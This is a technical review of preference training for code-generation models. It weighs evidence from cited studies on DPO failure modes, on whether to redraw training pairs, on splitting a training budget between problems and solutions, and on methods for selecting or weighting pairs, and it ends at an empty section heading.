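$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

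Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained and reference models, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and falls beyond it. Under this description, quality depends on how far the model has moved from the reference, regardless of the number of epochs. Redrawing does not limit that distance and may increase it, since new pairs produce larger updates than pairs the model has already learned.

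These experiments involved no code, so the results may not transfer to code models. Preferences between summaries depend partly on superficial features such as length, and the smaller models relied more on length. Unit tests don't reward length, but a model trained on passing programs could still learn irrelevant features that those programs happen to share.

An epoch is also a poor unit for comparing the two settings. In Gee and colleagues' DPO runs, StarCoder-1B trained on 183 pairs per epoch, or 5,490 over 30 epochs, and both pass@1 and pass@100 improved. That is less training than a quarter of an epoch on any dataset with more than about 22,000 pairs.

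### Correct programs can become less likely

DPO can lower the probability of the chosen programs as well as the rejected ones. Yin, Ni and colleagues measured this on three code models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025). They trained each model on 2,500 examples and, every 100 updates, computed the average log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected programs in 500 of those examples.

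SFT steadily raised the probability of the chosen programs. DPO lowered the probability of both the chosen and the rejected programs, but the rejected ones fell further. The chosen programs became less likely even when the model had already gone through SFT. All 500 examples came from the training data, so DPO was making the model less likely to write the programs it was being trained to prefer.

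In an example from Yin and colleagues, the reference model gives three possible answers probabilities of 30%, 20% and 50%, and the only training pair has the first answer as chosen and the second as rejected. If the probabilities move to 20%, 1% and 79%, with $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.57, although the chosen answer has become less likely.

That example shows that the loss permits such a fall. To see how an update can cause one, let $u$ be the gradient of the chosen program's log-probability and $v$ the gradient of the rejected program's. A small DPO step moves the parameters by $\eta(u-v)$, where $\eta$ is the step size including the pair's weight. The two log-probabilities then change by approximately

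$$\Delta_{\text{chosen}} = \eta\,(u\cdot u - u\cdot v), \qquad \Delta_{\text{rejected}} = \eta\,(u\cdot v - v\cdot v)$$

The difference between these changes is $\eta\,\lVert u-v\rVert^2$, which is never negative, so the step widens the margin whether the chosen program becomes more or less likely. The chosen program becomes less likely whenever $u\cdot v$ is larger than $u\cdot u$. For example, if $u\cdot u = 1$, $v\cdot v = 4$, $u\cdot v = 1.5$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the chosen program's log-probability falls by 0.05 and the rejected program's falls by 0.25.

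Preference training lowers the probability of the working program when its gradient overlaps with that of the rejected program and the rejected program's gradient is larger. Overlap is common because programs that solve the same problem share a lot of code. Less probable tokens also tend to have larger gradients, so making an unlikely failing program less likely can also lower the probability of a more likely working one.

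Repeating a pair could make this worse, because each pass makes the failing program less likely and its gradient larger. But the pair's weight shrinks at the same time, and the effect can occur the first time a pair appears. Redrawing would add new failing programs and raise the probability of a larger number of working ones, but it would not remove the overlap that causes the problem.

Yin and colleagues observed that the lost probability moved to the output that was already most likely. Earlier researchers called this the squeezing effect. Whether it helps or hurts depends on whether that output works. The training pair doesn't contain this information, for the same reason that DPO cannot control the probability of answers outside its data.

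### Lower probability does not always mean worse code

Despite the falling probabilities, DPO usually improved the models' success rate. In their main experiment, Yin and colleagues trained six models for up to five epochs, with one fixed pair for each of 3,868 APPS problems. They then sampled five programs for each of 500 test problems. The table gives pass@5, where one point is five problems:

| Model | Before | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO |
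|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.4% | 6.2% | 2.6% | 3.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 8.6% | 9.6% | 8.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 9.4% | 14.8% | 11.0% | 14.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 17.8% | 22.0% | 18.6% | 22.0% |
| Magicoder 6.7B | 16.0% | 22.0% | 18.2% | 20.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 20.8% | 27.0% | 25.4% | 25.8% |

DPO beat the original model in five of six cases, though SFT did better in all six. Adding DPO after SFT lowered the score for five models and left the sixth unchanged.

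The success rate can rise even as the chosen programs become less likely, because any one program is so improbable to begin with. If a program's log-probability falls from −20 to −30, its probability drops from about 2 in a billion to about 1 in 10 trillion. Neither probability adds noticeably to pass@5, which depends on the combined probability of all working programs.

Rafailov and colleagues give another reason not to treat the fall in the preferred answers' probability as a failure. If the reference model has already learned to produce these answers, the average change in their log-probability is roughly the negative of the KL divergence from the reference model to the trained one, so their average log-probability has to fall as soon as the model changes. In the summarisation experiments, win rates at first improved as the preferred answers lost probability, and declined only when the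 probability fell further.

The same reasoning applies to a pool of the model's own samples, but only to the pool as a whole. If 14% of the samples work, those can become more likely on average as long as the failing 86% become sufficiently less likely. A drop in the average likelihood of the working programs is therefore more informative than a drop across the whole pool, though neither is enough to show that the model has got worse.

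Yin and colleagues also tried to prevent the fall by mixing the two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of the chosen program. Training therefore relies mostly on SFT at first and shifts towards DPO as the chosen program becomes more likely. The mixture raised the probability of chosen programs and lowered that of rejected ones. Its pass@5 was higher than DPO's for five of the six models, but it never beat SFT alone.

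SFT may have had an advantage here because people and three larger models, with 32 to 34 billion parameters, had written the solutions. The smaller models could learn from stronger programmers, which they cannot do with a pool of their own samples. The researchers had also collected 120,833 working solutions to 4,500 problems, about 27 per problem, but trained on a single fixed pair for each problem. They could have redrawn the chosen programs without generating more samples.

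### Failing programs contain correct code

A failing program is often mostly correct, but DPO lowers the probability of the whole program. *Alignment with Fill-In-the-Middle for Enhancing Code Generation* (2025) gives the example of a function that is correct except for a mistake on line 16. Ordinary DPO trains the model against the correct lines as well.

The damage depends on which working program is paired with the failing one. Suppose a failing answer to the duplicate-element problem uses nested loops but starts the inner loop one position too early, so it compares each number with itself. If the chosen program is the correct nested-loop version, the two programs are identical up to the mistake, and the shared opening does not affect the margin. The code after the mistake is also the same in both, so the upward and downward pushes on its probability largely cancel.

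If the rejected program uses nested loops and the chosen one uses a set, nothing in the pair offsets the training against loops, so the model can become less likely to write any nested-loop solution, including a correct one. On a static dataset, this pair would appear in all 30 epochs. With redrawing, the model would also train on pairs in which a correct nested-loop program is chosen, if the pool contains one.

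*Alignment with Fill-In-the-Middle for Enhancing Code Generation* concludes that DPO needs a large dataset to make up for the penalties on correct code. Redrawing is an easy way to get more pairs, so this is one of the failures it is most likely to reduce, although no experiment appears to have tested whether it does.

A more direct solution is to train only on the part of the program that matters. The same paper does this by comparing only the middle sections of two programs, with the surrounding code given. *Focused-DPO* (2025) concentrates training on the points in a program where errors are most likely. It improved accuracy on HumanEval, MBPP and their stricter versions by an average of 4.79% relative to its baseline.

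### When held-out loss stops improving

The clearest sign of ordinary overfitting comes from an SFT stage. In *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM*, Sivapiran and Uddin (2026) trained five pretrained models and their instruction-tuned versions, all with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote several solutions to each task, and the researchers randomly kept one that passed and one that failed. They then ran SFT on the passing programs, followed by DPO on the pairs.

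In pilot runs of the SFT stage, held-out loss levelled off after 120,000 steps while training loss kept falling. The researchers therefore stopped both stages at that point, which they describe as two full epochs. The widening gap suggests that the model was learning details of particular solutions, a kind of overfitting that redrawing should delay. The discarded solutions could have supplied the pool to redraw from. But held-out loss did not rise, and the researchers do not report whether longer training would have made the programs worse.

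Sivapiran and Uddin describe results for functional correctness that range from a 42% improvement to a "catastrophic failure" of −40%. Both are relative changes in HumanEval pass@1, and the second is much less serious than it sounds:

| Model and benchmark | Before | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, HumanEval | 37.2% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| CodeLlama-7B, HumanEval | 3.0% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
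| CodeLlama-7B, MBPP | 55.6% | 60.8% | 60.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, HumanEval | 61.0% | 57.9% | 56.1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MBPP | 64.6% | 60.1% | 63.0% |

Llama-3-8B went from about 61 to 87 solved problems out of 164. CodeLlama-7B fell from five to three, a 40% drop, but SFT had already reduced it to two, so DPO added one. The same model improved on MBPP. The drop is therefore no evidence that preference training damaged the model.

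Llama-3-8B-Instruct's losses are better evidence of harm, and much of that harm came from SFT. On MBPP, SFT lowered the scores of four of the five instruction-tuned models and left the fifth unchanged. DPO then raised all five, but three stayed below their original scores. On HumanEval, DPO lowered the scores of four of the five, mostly by only a few problems.

Two epochs are too few for heavy repetition, so another cause is more likely. Instruction-tuned models have already trained on carefully selected answers, and further SFT on randomly selected passing programs of their own may undo some of that training. Redrawing would supply more programs of the same quality, so it would probably not prevent the decline. A developer could compare the SFT model with the original before starting DPO, since Sivapiran and Uddin found that only a quarter of the models that got worse during SFT fully recovered.

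### Memorising the preference data

Preference training can also make a model reproduce its training examples. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024) trained two Gemma models with IPO and compared how much they had memorised before and after training. The 2-billion-parameter model memorised 18.2% of one set of coding examples, and the 7-billion-parameter model memorised 19.5%. When the researchers used the same examples to train a reward model for reinforcement learning, the resulting code model memorised only 0.9%.

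In reinforcement learning, the code model learns from the reward model's scores, whereas DPO and IPO train it directly on the text of the examples. IPO sets a finite target for each margin, so these results also show that limiting the margin does not prevent memorisation.

Memorisation depended heavily on the type of data. On a second set of examples, both models memorised only 0.6% after IPO. Redrawing should reduce memorisation, because Catal and colleagues found that models were more likely to memorise snippets that appeared more often. But the comparison between IPO and reinforcement learning did not vary how often each example appeared, so it does not show how much of the 18% to 20% memorisation came from repetition.

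### Fewer kinds of working program

Evidence on whether fine-tuning narrows a model's output is mixed. *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues, 2025) compared four related models with 7 billion parameters on HumanEval: a pretrained model, one trained with SFT, one with reinforcement learning, and one with both. The researchers sampled 128 answers per problem, grouped those with similar text and counted the groups. The SFT model had more groups of correct answers than the pretrained model, while reinforcement learning reduced the number of groups of incorrect answers.

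This does not necessarily mean that SFT taught the model to write more kinds of program. The answers included long reasoning, so two answers with the same final code could fall into different groups. The number of groups can also rise simply because there are more correct answers to divide, for example if a model goes from 40 correct answers to 100.

The source of the training data probably matters most. The SFT model had learned from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model whose output could contain approaches the SFT model did not already use. Fithian and colleagues instead trained a model on its own independently sampled solutions, and its working programs became more alike. Gee and colleagues also used the models' own samples, and SFT often lowered pass@100 even with redrawing.

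Repeating the same solutions does not always reduce variety. Matsutani and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for five epochs on one written-out answer per problem, and the number of groups of correct answers still increased on competition maths problems. This result suggests that a varied teacher can matter more than several answers to each problem, though they did not run the test on code.

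None of these experiments counted distinct programs before and after DPO. The squeezing effect suggests DPO should concentrate probability on fewer programs, but in Gee and colleagues' experiments pass@100 nearly always rose after DPO. Both can be true because pass@100 does not measure variety. Redrawing can stop a model from arbitrarily favouring one stored solution, but it cannot add approaches missing from the pool.

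### Which failures redrawing can address

| Failure | Likely cause | Would redrawing help? |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on supplied pairs solves no CodeContests problems | Programs in the pairs differ too much from the model's own | No, unless the developer also changes the source of the pool |
| Iterative DPO scores below SFT on APPS | Hard problems with few working samples, and possibly human-written chosen programs | Unlikely, because the pool has little to draw from |
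| Quality peaks during the first epoch | The model moves too far from the reference | No, and it may increase the distance |
| Chosen programs become less likely | Overlapping gradients of chosen and rejected programs | Partly, by including more working programs |
| Training penalises correct code in failing programs | The working program in the pair takes a different approach | Probably, if the pool has working programs that share the code |
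| Held-out loss levels off while training loss falls | The model learns details of repeated solutions | Probably |
| Instruction-tuned models get worse during SFT | Their own samples are less useful than their earlier training data | Unlikely |
| The model memorises training pairs | Direct training on the text, probably made worse by repetition | Probably, but no one has measured by how much |
| Working programs become more alike | A pool with little variety, or repeated training on one solution | Only as far as the pool itself is varied |

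## Dividing a training budget between problems, solutions and epochs

A developer with a budget of 64,000 training examples could use 64,000 problems with one solution each, 16,000 with four or 8,000 with eight. The developer can also vary the number of epochs, since eight passes over 8,000 examples take as much training as one pass over 64,000. Training on all $K$ stored solutions to each of $P$ problems for $E$ epochs requires processing $P \times K \times E$ examples. Redrawing one solution per problem at each epoch requires only $P \times E$, but building the pool of solutions takes sampling and testing, and the same effort could go into finding more problems.

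### More problems or more solutions

For competition programming, more problems helped most. In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on machine-written problems whose solutions included long reasoning, and compared the three ways of dividing 64,000 examples described above. Scores on LiveCodeBench were highest with 64,000 problems, lower with 16,000 and lowest with 8,000.

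They also compared two datasets of 200,000 examples:

| Training data | pass@1 | pass@8 | Easy problems | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 problems, one solution each | 60.3% | 77.0% | 96.8% | 73.3% | 37.8% |
| 25,000 problems, eight solutions each | 52.5% | 74.9% | 82.0% | 67.4% | 27.7% |

The gap was 7.8 points at pass@1 but only 2.1 at pass@8. The model with eight solutions per problem was less reliable, but given eight tries it solved almost as many problems. A model trained on one checked solution to each of 64,000 problems scored 53.4% at pass@1, matching the score in the second row with less than a third as many examples.

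The new problems took a lot of computation to make. Wu and colleagues discarded about 37% of the generated tasks because GPT-5 could not pass a single test on them. For each remaining problem, they sampled eight candidate solutions, 1.6 million in all, and they ran programs about 24 million times to choose the best candidates. When people checked 150 of the resulting problems, 90% were well defined and 87% of the chosen solutions were correct. The model trained on the same chosen solution in all eight epochs, although redrawing from the correct solutions among the seven rejected candidates would have needed little extra computation.

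The difficulty of the added problems also matters. Gureja and colleagues kept dataset size constant and compared a mix of 40% hard and 20% easy problems with one that reversed those shares. The harder mix raised average pass@1 by 6 points. This result counts against using a pool of the model's own solutions, because such a pool loses the hardest problems.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, estimated the value of problems and solutions together. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on seven datasets of maths and code, ranging from 36,000 examples to 2.2 million, and fitted the average accuracy on four tests with

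$$\text{accuracy} = a\,\log_2 P + b\,\log_2 K + c$$

after rescaling both logarithms to have a standard deviation of 1. The fit gave $a = 4.83$ for problems and $b = 2.64$ for solutions per problem, and it explained 98.9% of the variation in accuracy.

That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the formula has three adjustable constants and was fitted to only seven datasets. The first four datasets had one solution per problem, and the other three increased both the number of problems and the solutions per problem, so the two effects are hard to separate. The coefficients are also per standard deviation, not per doubling. The number of problems grew about tenfold, or 3.4 doublings, while solutions per problem rose from one to about 5.7, or 2.5 doublings. A standard deviation therefore probably covers more doublings for problems than for solutions, so the advantage of doubling problems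 over doubling solutions is likely smaller than the coefficients of 4.83 and 2.64 imply.

In maths, how the budget is divided between problems and solutions may hardly matter. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, tried six splits, from 500 problems with 128 attempts each to 16,000 problems with four attempts each, and trained on the correct attempts. Average accuracy on five maths tests stayed nearly flat for all four models. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) found the same on a tiny scale, where 10 problems with five solutions each did about as well as 50 problems with one solution each.

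Yu and colleagues think the models already know most of the mathematics and mainly learn a way of working through problems. Their evidence is that models trained only on reasoning with wrong final answers reached 97.7% of the accuracy of models trained on correct reasoning. A small set of problems can demonstrate a way of working as well as a large one. Competition programming may depend more on knowing particular algorithms, and Wu and colleagues suggest that a wider range of problems helps by covering more algorithms.

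### What extra solutions add

More solutions can help even when repeating the existing ones has stopped helping. Liu and colleagues' two largest datasets contained similar problems, but the larger one had nearly twice as many solutions to each. Accuracy levelled off after five or six epochs on both, and the model trained on the larger dataset stayed ahead throughout, so more epochs on the smaller one would probably not have closed the gap. This result favours redrawing, although neither dataset was redrawn between epochs and an epoch on the larger one involved nearly twice as much training.

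Some problems may need several solutions before a small model can solve them. In *CoScale-RL*, Chen, Gao and Wu (2026) took 90 problems in combinatorics and probability and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct separately on one, two, three, four, five, seven and ten solutions to each, all written by a larger model. They counted a problem as solvable if at least one of 16 sampled answers was correct. Many problems needed only a few solutions, but a long tail needed more. On average, less than 10% of an answer matched the opening of any training solution, so the model was not simply reciting what it had been trained on.

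Two features of the experiment exaggerate the number of solutions needed. First, each run lasted 12 epochs, so training on ten solutions also meant training on ten times as many examples as training on one. Second, the model can fail all 16 samples by chance. If its true success rate on a problem is 5%, this happens 44% of the time, and the problem appears to need more solutions even though the model can already solve it occasionally.

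Chen and colleagues also compared training on 90 problems with 20 solutions each against training on 1,800 problems with one solution each. Pass@1 was 11.5% with 90 problems and 3.8% with 1,800. But they tested each model on problems from its own training set, and the model with 90 problems had trained on each one 240 times, compared with 12 times for the other model. The comparison shows how to teach a model particular hard problems, which can be useful before reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show which dataset better prepares a model for new problems.

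Their results on new problems were mixed. They fine-tuned a 0.5-billion-parameter model on about 30,000 solutions to 4,700 problems, and compared it with a model trained on 32,000 problems with one solution each. The model trained on several solutions per problem scored higher on two of five test sets and lower on three. On MATH-500, for example, it scored 23.2% and the other model scored 17.9%, but it had scored 24.7% before fine-tuning.

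The case for training on several solutions per problem is stronger when the model gets many tries at each problem. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) fine-tuned Olmo-7B on answers that reasoned either in code or in ordinary language. The model increasingly favoured a few ways of answering when the two styles were mixed only across the dataset, but mixing them within each problem largely preserved its coverage, which is its chance of finding a correct answer among many samples.

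A dataset with one solution to each of 200,000 problems gets its variety from the problems, while redrawing adds different solutions to the same problem. This could explain why the models in *X-Coder* were much closer at pass@8 than at pass@1. A few solutions per problem may be enough, since coverage levelled off at between three and seven when Fithian and colleagues trained a model on deliberately different programs.

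### Repeating a smaller set

The strongest evidence for repetition comes from Kopiczko and colleagues, who kept the number of updates at 51,200. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four answer options, Olmo3-7B scored 34.0% after 16 epochs on 3,200 examples and 11.5% after one epoch on 51,200. They used the learning rate that worked best for the single-epoch run, so tuning did not favour repetition.

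Average accuracy on GPQA and two years of AIME, a maths competition, was as follows:

| Epochs | Examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

The models stopped improving at about the point where they had memorised their training examples. After 16 epochs, each model's top prediction matched at least 97.7% of the training tokens. Beyond that point, Olmo3-7B stayed level, while both Qwen models declined. Qwen3-4B, which memorised fastest, also peaked earliest.

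Learning to finish answers explains much of the improvement, because a model that reaches the length limit before giving an answer scores nothing. Kopiczko and colleagues measured this in a separate evaluation of Olmo3-7B on GPQA:

| Epochs | Answers finished | Correct, of those finished | Correct, of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| 4 | 62% | 46% | 28% |
| 16 | 99% | 41% | 40% |

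The share of finished answers and the overall score both tripled, while accuracy among finished answers hardly changed. Between 1 and 16 epochs, the model finished 537 more answers and got 212 more right. That is 39%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the model was not just finishing with guesses. Repetition seems to have helped it use knowledge it already had.

This kind of gain should matter less for short programs. The training data included some code, but all three tests were in maths and science.

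*X-Coder* provides some evidence that repeating problems helps code models. With long reasoning in the solutions, going from three to eight epochs on the same 200,000 problems raised the LiveCodeBench score from 42.9% to 60.3%. With short reasoning, which is closer to the programs in a typical pool, the score rose from 35.0% to 43.1%. However, eight epochs involve 2.7 times as much training as three, so the result does not show that repeating problems is better than adding new ones.

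The quality of the solutions affects how much adding examples helps. In another experiment, Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B for 16 epochs on maths solutions written by either a 0.6-billion-parameter model or an 8-billion-parameter one. Increasing the number of examples from 400 to 1,600 raised average accuracy from 26.1% to 35.5% with the larger model's solutions, but only from 20.6% to 20.8% with the smaller model's. A weak code model that generates its own pool of solutions may likewise gain little from enlarging the pool, although tests would remove many of the wrong solutions.

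### How often problems and solutions recur

The results on repetition and on new problems conflict less than they seem to. The best model in *X-Coder* trained on each example eight times, so its success isn't evidence against repetition. The table lists separately how often a run used each problem and each solution. The last two rows show a problem with 14 working solutions under the 30-epoch schedule used in Code-Optimise.

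| Training run | Uses of each problem | Uses of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, 64,000 problems × 1 solution, 8 epochs | 8 | 8 |
| Wu and colleagues, 8,000 × 8, 8 epochs | 64 | 8 |
| Chen and colleagues, 1,800 × 1, 12 epochs | 12 | 12 |
| Chen and colleagues, 90 × 20, 12 epochs | 240 | 12 |
| Kopiczko and colleagues, 51,200 × 1, 1 epoch | 1 | 1 |
| Kopiczko and colleagues, 3,200 × 1, 16 epochs | 16 | 16 |
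| One fixed solution, 30 epochs | 30 | 30 |
| One redrawn solution per epoch, 30 epochs | 30 | about 2 |

Wu et al. and Chen et al. changed how often each problem recurred, but not how often each solution did. Kopiczko et al. changed both together. None of the three groups changed only how often each solution recurred, which is what redrawing does.

Kopiczko and colleagues found that Olmo3-7B learned to finish its answers through repetition, which raises a concern about redrawing long reasoning. Redrawing would slow this learning if it requires training on the same text repeatedly, but would do no harm if repeating the problems is enough.

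A cautious developer could keep each solution for several epochs before redrawing. Over 16 epochs, for example, a model could train on four solutions to each problem for four epochs each, instead of one solution for all 16 epochs or a new one every epoch.

### When to build a pool and when to add problems

A rough calculation shows which conditions favour redrawing. Let $c_p$ be the cost of finding or writing a problem with tests, $c_s$ the cost of obtaining one working solution and $c_t$ the cost of training on one example. With redrawing, the total cost is

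$$P\,(c_p + K c_s + E c_t)$$

Suppose that accuracy rises by $a$ points each time the number of problems doubles and by $b$ points each time the number of solutions per problem doubles, with $a$ larger than $b$. For a fixed total cost and number of epochs, the best number of solutions per problem is then

$$K = \frac{b}{a-b}\cdot\frac{c_p + E c_t}{c_s}$$

because at that point the last unit of money brings the same gain whether it pays for problems or for solutions. The best $K$ grows when problems are expensive or the run has many epochs, and shrinks when working solutions are expensive. The number of epochs matters because each new problem adds $E$ training examples, while a new solution in the pool adds none.

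The coefficients from *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* give $b/(a-b) = 1.2$ if a standard deviation covers equally many doublings for problems and solutions. The table uses that value and sets the cost of training on one example to 1:

| Situation | $c_p$ | $c_s$ | Epochs | Best $K$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce problems, short programs that the model often gets right | 50 | 1 | 30 | 96 |
| Cheap machine-written problems, short run | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3.6 |
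| Hard problems that the model solves once in 100 tries | 10 | 100 | 10 | 0.24 |

These values are upper limits. A run cannot use more solutions per problem than it has epochs, so the first developer could use at most 30 and the second at most two. With a single epoch, redrawing is the same as using a static dataset. The formula also assumes that a redrawn solution helps as much as one trained on in every epoch, as in the experiments of Liu and colleagues. If redrawn solutions help less, $b$ is smaller and so is the best $K$.

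A value below one means that even the first solution uses a lot of the budget compared with the problem. The developer would then do better to find easier problems or take solutions from a stronger model than to keep sampling. The budget needed for a working solution depends heavily on the model's success rate. A model that succeeds 14% of the time needs about seven samples for each working program, while one that succeeds 1% of the time needs 100.

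Once a developer has sampled and tested many solutions per problem, as Wu and colleagues did, redrawing from that pool takes almost no extra compute and leaves the budget for adding problems nearly untouched. Liu and colleagues recommend extra solutions as a fallback for when new problems become hard to find. This is likely with a rare programming language or a company's internal library, which may have only a few hundred problems with tests. For ordinary Python, public collections such as APPS offer thousands of problems, and developers should add some of those before building a large pool of solutions for a few hundred.

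## Selecting pairs by rule and generating new ones during training

Redrawing picks pairs at random from a pool that stays the same throughout training. A developer could instead choose pairs by a rule, or replace the pool with new samples as the model changes. Selection rules have improved chat models trained on unreliable labels, but their value for code is largely untested. New samples reflect the model's current mistakes, but generating them can make a run take many times more compute.

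### Choosing pairs within each batch

Huang, Ban and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Batch-Wise Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization*, train a small network, the scheduler, to decide which pairs to use. Their method, SamS, goes through a fixed dataset in batches of 64 pairs. For each batch:

1. The language model computes the DPO loss on all 64 pairs.
2. The software works out a reward for each pair it used from the previous batch, and the scheduler learns to predict those rewards.
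3. The scheduler predicts a reward for each of the 64 new pairs, and the software keeps the 32 with the highest predictions.
4. The language model trains on those 32 pairs.

The reward has two parts. The first is shared by the whole batch and measures how far the loss fell between one batch and the next. The second is specific to each pair. It is higher when the margin is large, which suggests a clear label, and when the model gives the chosen answer a low probability, which suggests the model can still learn from the pair. A second network predicts the scheduler's errors, and SamS adds this prediction to the score so that it also tries pairs whose value is uncertain.

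Ordinary DPO needs the losses from step 1 anyway, so SamS adds little computation. A run with Llama-3-8B took 2.4 hours instead of 2.3 and used about 18% less memory. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark on which a judge model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, corrected for length:

| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 17.1% | 26.0% |
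| DPO on all pairs | 26.8% | 40.3% |
| DPO on a random half of each batch | 25.2% | 37.5% |
| DPO on the half chosen by SamS | 33.6% | 42.2% |

Part of the gain seems to come from avoiding bad labels. When Huang and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels in one dataset, DPO's accuracy at predicting held-out preferences fell from about 64% to 58%, while accuracy with SamS fell from 67% to 64%. They also report that SamS's advantage shrinks when good pairs are plentiful. Selection should therefore help less when unit tests are reliable than when they are weak.

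None of these experiments involved running generated programs. A small code dataset would also give the scheduler little to learn from. StarCoder-1B's 5,490 training pairs fill only 86 batches of 64, whereas one pass over the Llama-3 data fills about 900. Dropping half of each batch would drop half of the problems, so some problems could go unused for many epochs. Drawing two pairs per problem and keeping the better one would avoid this.

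### Weighting pairs by quality and progress

A rule can also keep every pair but change how much each one counts. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Uni-DPO*, multiply each pair's DPO loss by two weights:

$$w_{\text{qual}} = \sigma\big(\eta\,(S_w - S_l)\big), \qquad w_{\text{perf}} = \big[\sigma(\tau - m')\big]^{\gamma}$$

$$m' = \beta\left(\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{|y_l|}\right)$$

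$S_w$ and $S_l$ are quality scores that a person or another model gives to the chosen and rejected answers. The first weight is larger when one answer is clearly better. The second weight depends on $m'$, a per-token measure of how strongly the model already favours the chosen answer, and shrinks as the model learns the pair. The constants $\eta$, $\tau$ and $\gamma$ set how sharply the weights change.

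With $\gamma = 3$ and $\tau = 0.8$, the second weight falls from 0.33 at $m' = 0$ to 0.012 at $m' = 2$. DPO's gradient weight falls by only a factor of four between margins of 0 and 2. Uni-DPO therefore reduces the weight of pairs much faster as the model learns them, which limits the damage from repeating them. Unlike redrawing, it does not give the model any new programs.

The method also adds a small SFT loss on the chosen answer, but only if the answer has a high quality score and the model has become less likely than the reference model to write it. This loss counters the fall in the probability of chosen programs described earlier.

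Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 of 43.7% with DPO and 47.2% with Uni-DPO. A 7-billion-parameter maths model averaged 51.6% accuracy on eight benchmarks with DPO and 56.8% with Uni-DPO. Peng and colleagues also show loss curves in which the second weight reduces overfitting. Removing that weight from the training of the base version of Llama-3-8B lowered its AlpacaEval 2 score from 23.8% to 22.1%, but raised its score on SedarEval, another test of open-ended answers, from 38.5% to 40.5%.

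The main experiments cover instruction following and maths, and none of them tests generated programs by running them. With pass/fail labels, the quality weight would be the same for every pair, and so have no useful effect, because every working program scores 1 and every failing one scores 0. The weight would be more useful for pairs that compare program speed, where it could reduce the influence of pairs with nearly equal running times.

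SamS and Uni-DPO also treat large margins in opposite ways. SamS rewards them as a sign of a clean label, while Uni-DPO gives those pairs less weight because the model has already learned them. A small margin can mean either that a pair is difficult or that its label is wrong. Uni-DPO's approach makes more sense if the developer trusts the tests.

### Random selection is a strong baseline

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) compared random selection with active preference learning on newly generated answers. At each step, the current model wrote several answers per prompt, a judge labelled the selected pairs, and the model trained on them with DPO. Active preference learning first chose the prompts on which the model was least certain, then the pairs with the largest difference in DPO's implied rewards. Both methods had the same labelling budget.

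They trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters for 625 steps, with three seeds per setting. The tasks were harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction following. The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a weak reward model, to OpenAI's GPT-5. The table shows how often the judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's, and how average accuracy on seven general benchmarks changed:

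| Model, task and judge | Wins, random | Wins, active | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions, GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | 85.5% | 78.5% | +0.1 | +1.2 |
| Gemma-2B, harmlessness, Beaver | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |

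Random selection had a higher win rate than active selection in 17 of the 27 combinations tested, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. Active selection took 20 times as long per cycle (181 seconds versus 9), mainly because of the extra scoring.

Active selection helped most when training was unstable. In the last row of the table, the standard deviation of the accuracy change was 16 points with random selection, which means that only some seeds collapsed. But active selection did not reliably prevent drops in accuracy. On the instruction-following task with DeBERTa as the judge, Llama-3.2-3B's average accuracy fell by 9 points with active selection and rose by 1 with random selection. With Skywork, a stronger reward model, as the judge, it fell by less than 1 point with active selection and by 10 with random selection.

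In one collapsed run, Gemma-2B ended up giving only empty answers, yet the Beaver judge still preferred more than 70% of them. Unit tests would fail an empty program, so this particular failure should not occur with code. Oh and colleagues list code generation among the areas they did not test.

Their result shows that a selection rule has to beat random choice with the same compute. It does not contradict the gains from SamS, which selects from stored pairs with noisy labels and reuses losses that training computes anyway. Both methods measure uncertainty by the total log-probability of an answer, which tends to be lower for longer answers. Without a correction for length, they would favour long programs when applied to code, whether or not the model learned more from them.

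### Sampling from the current model

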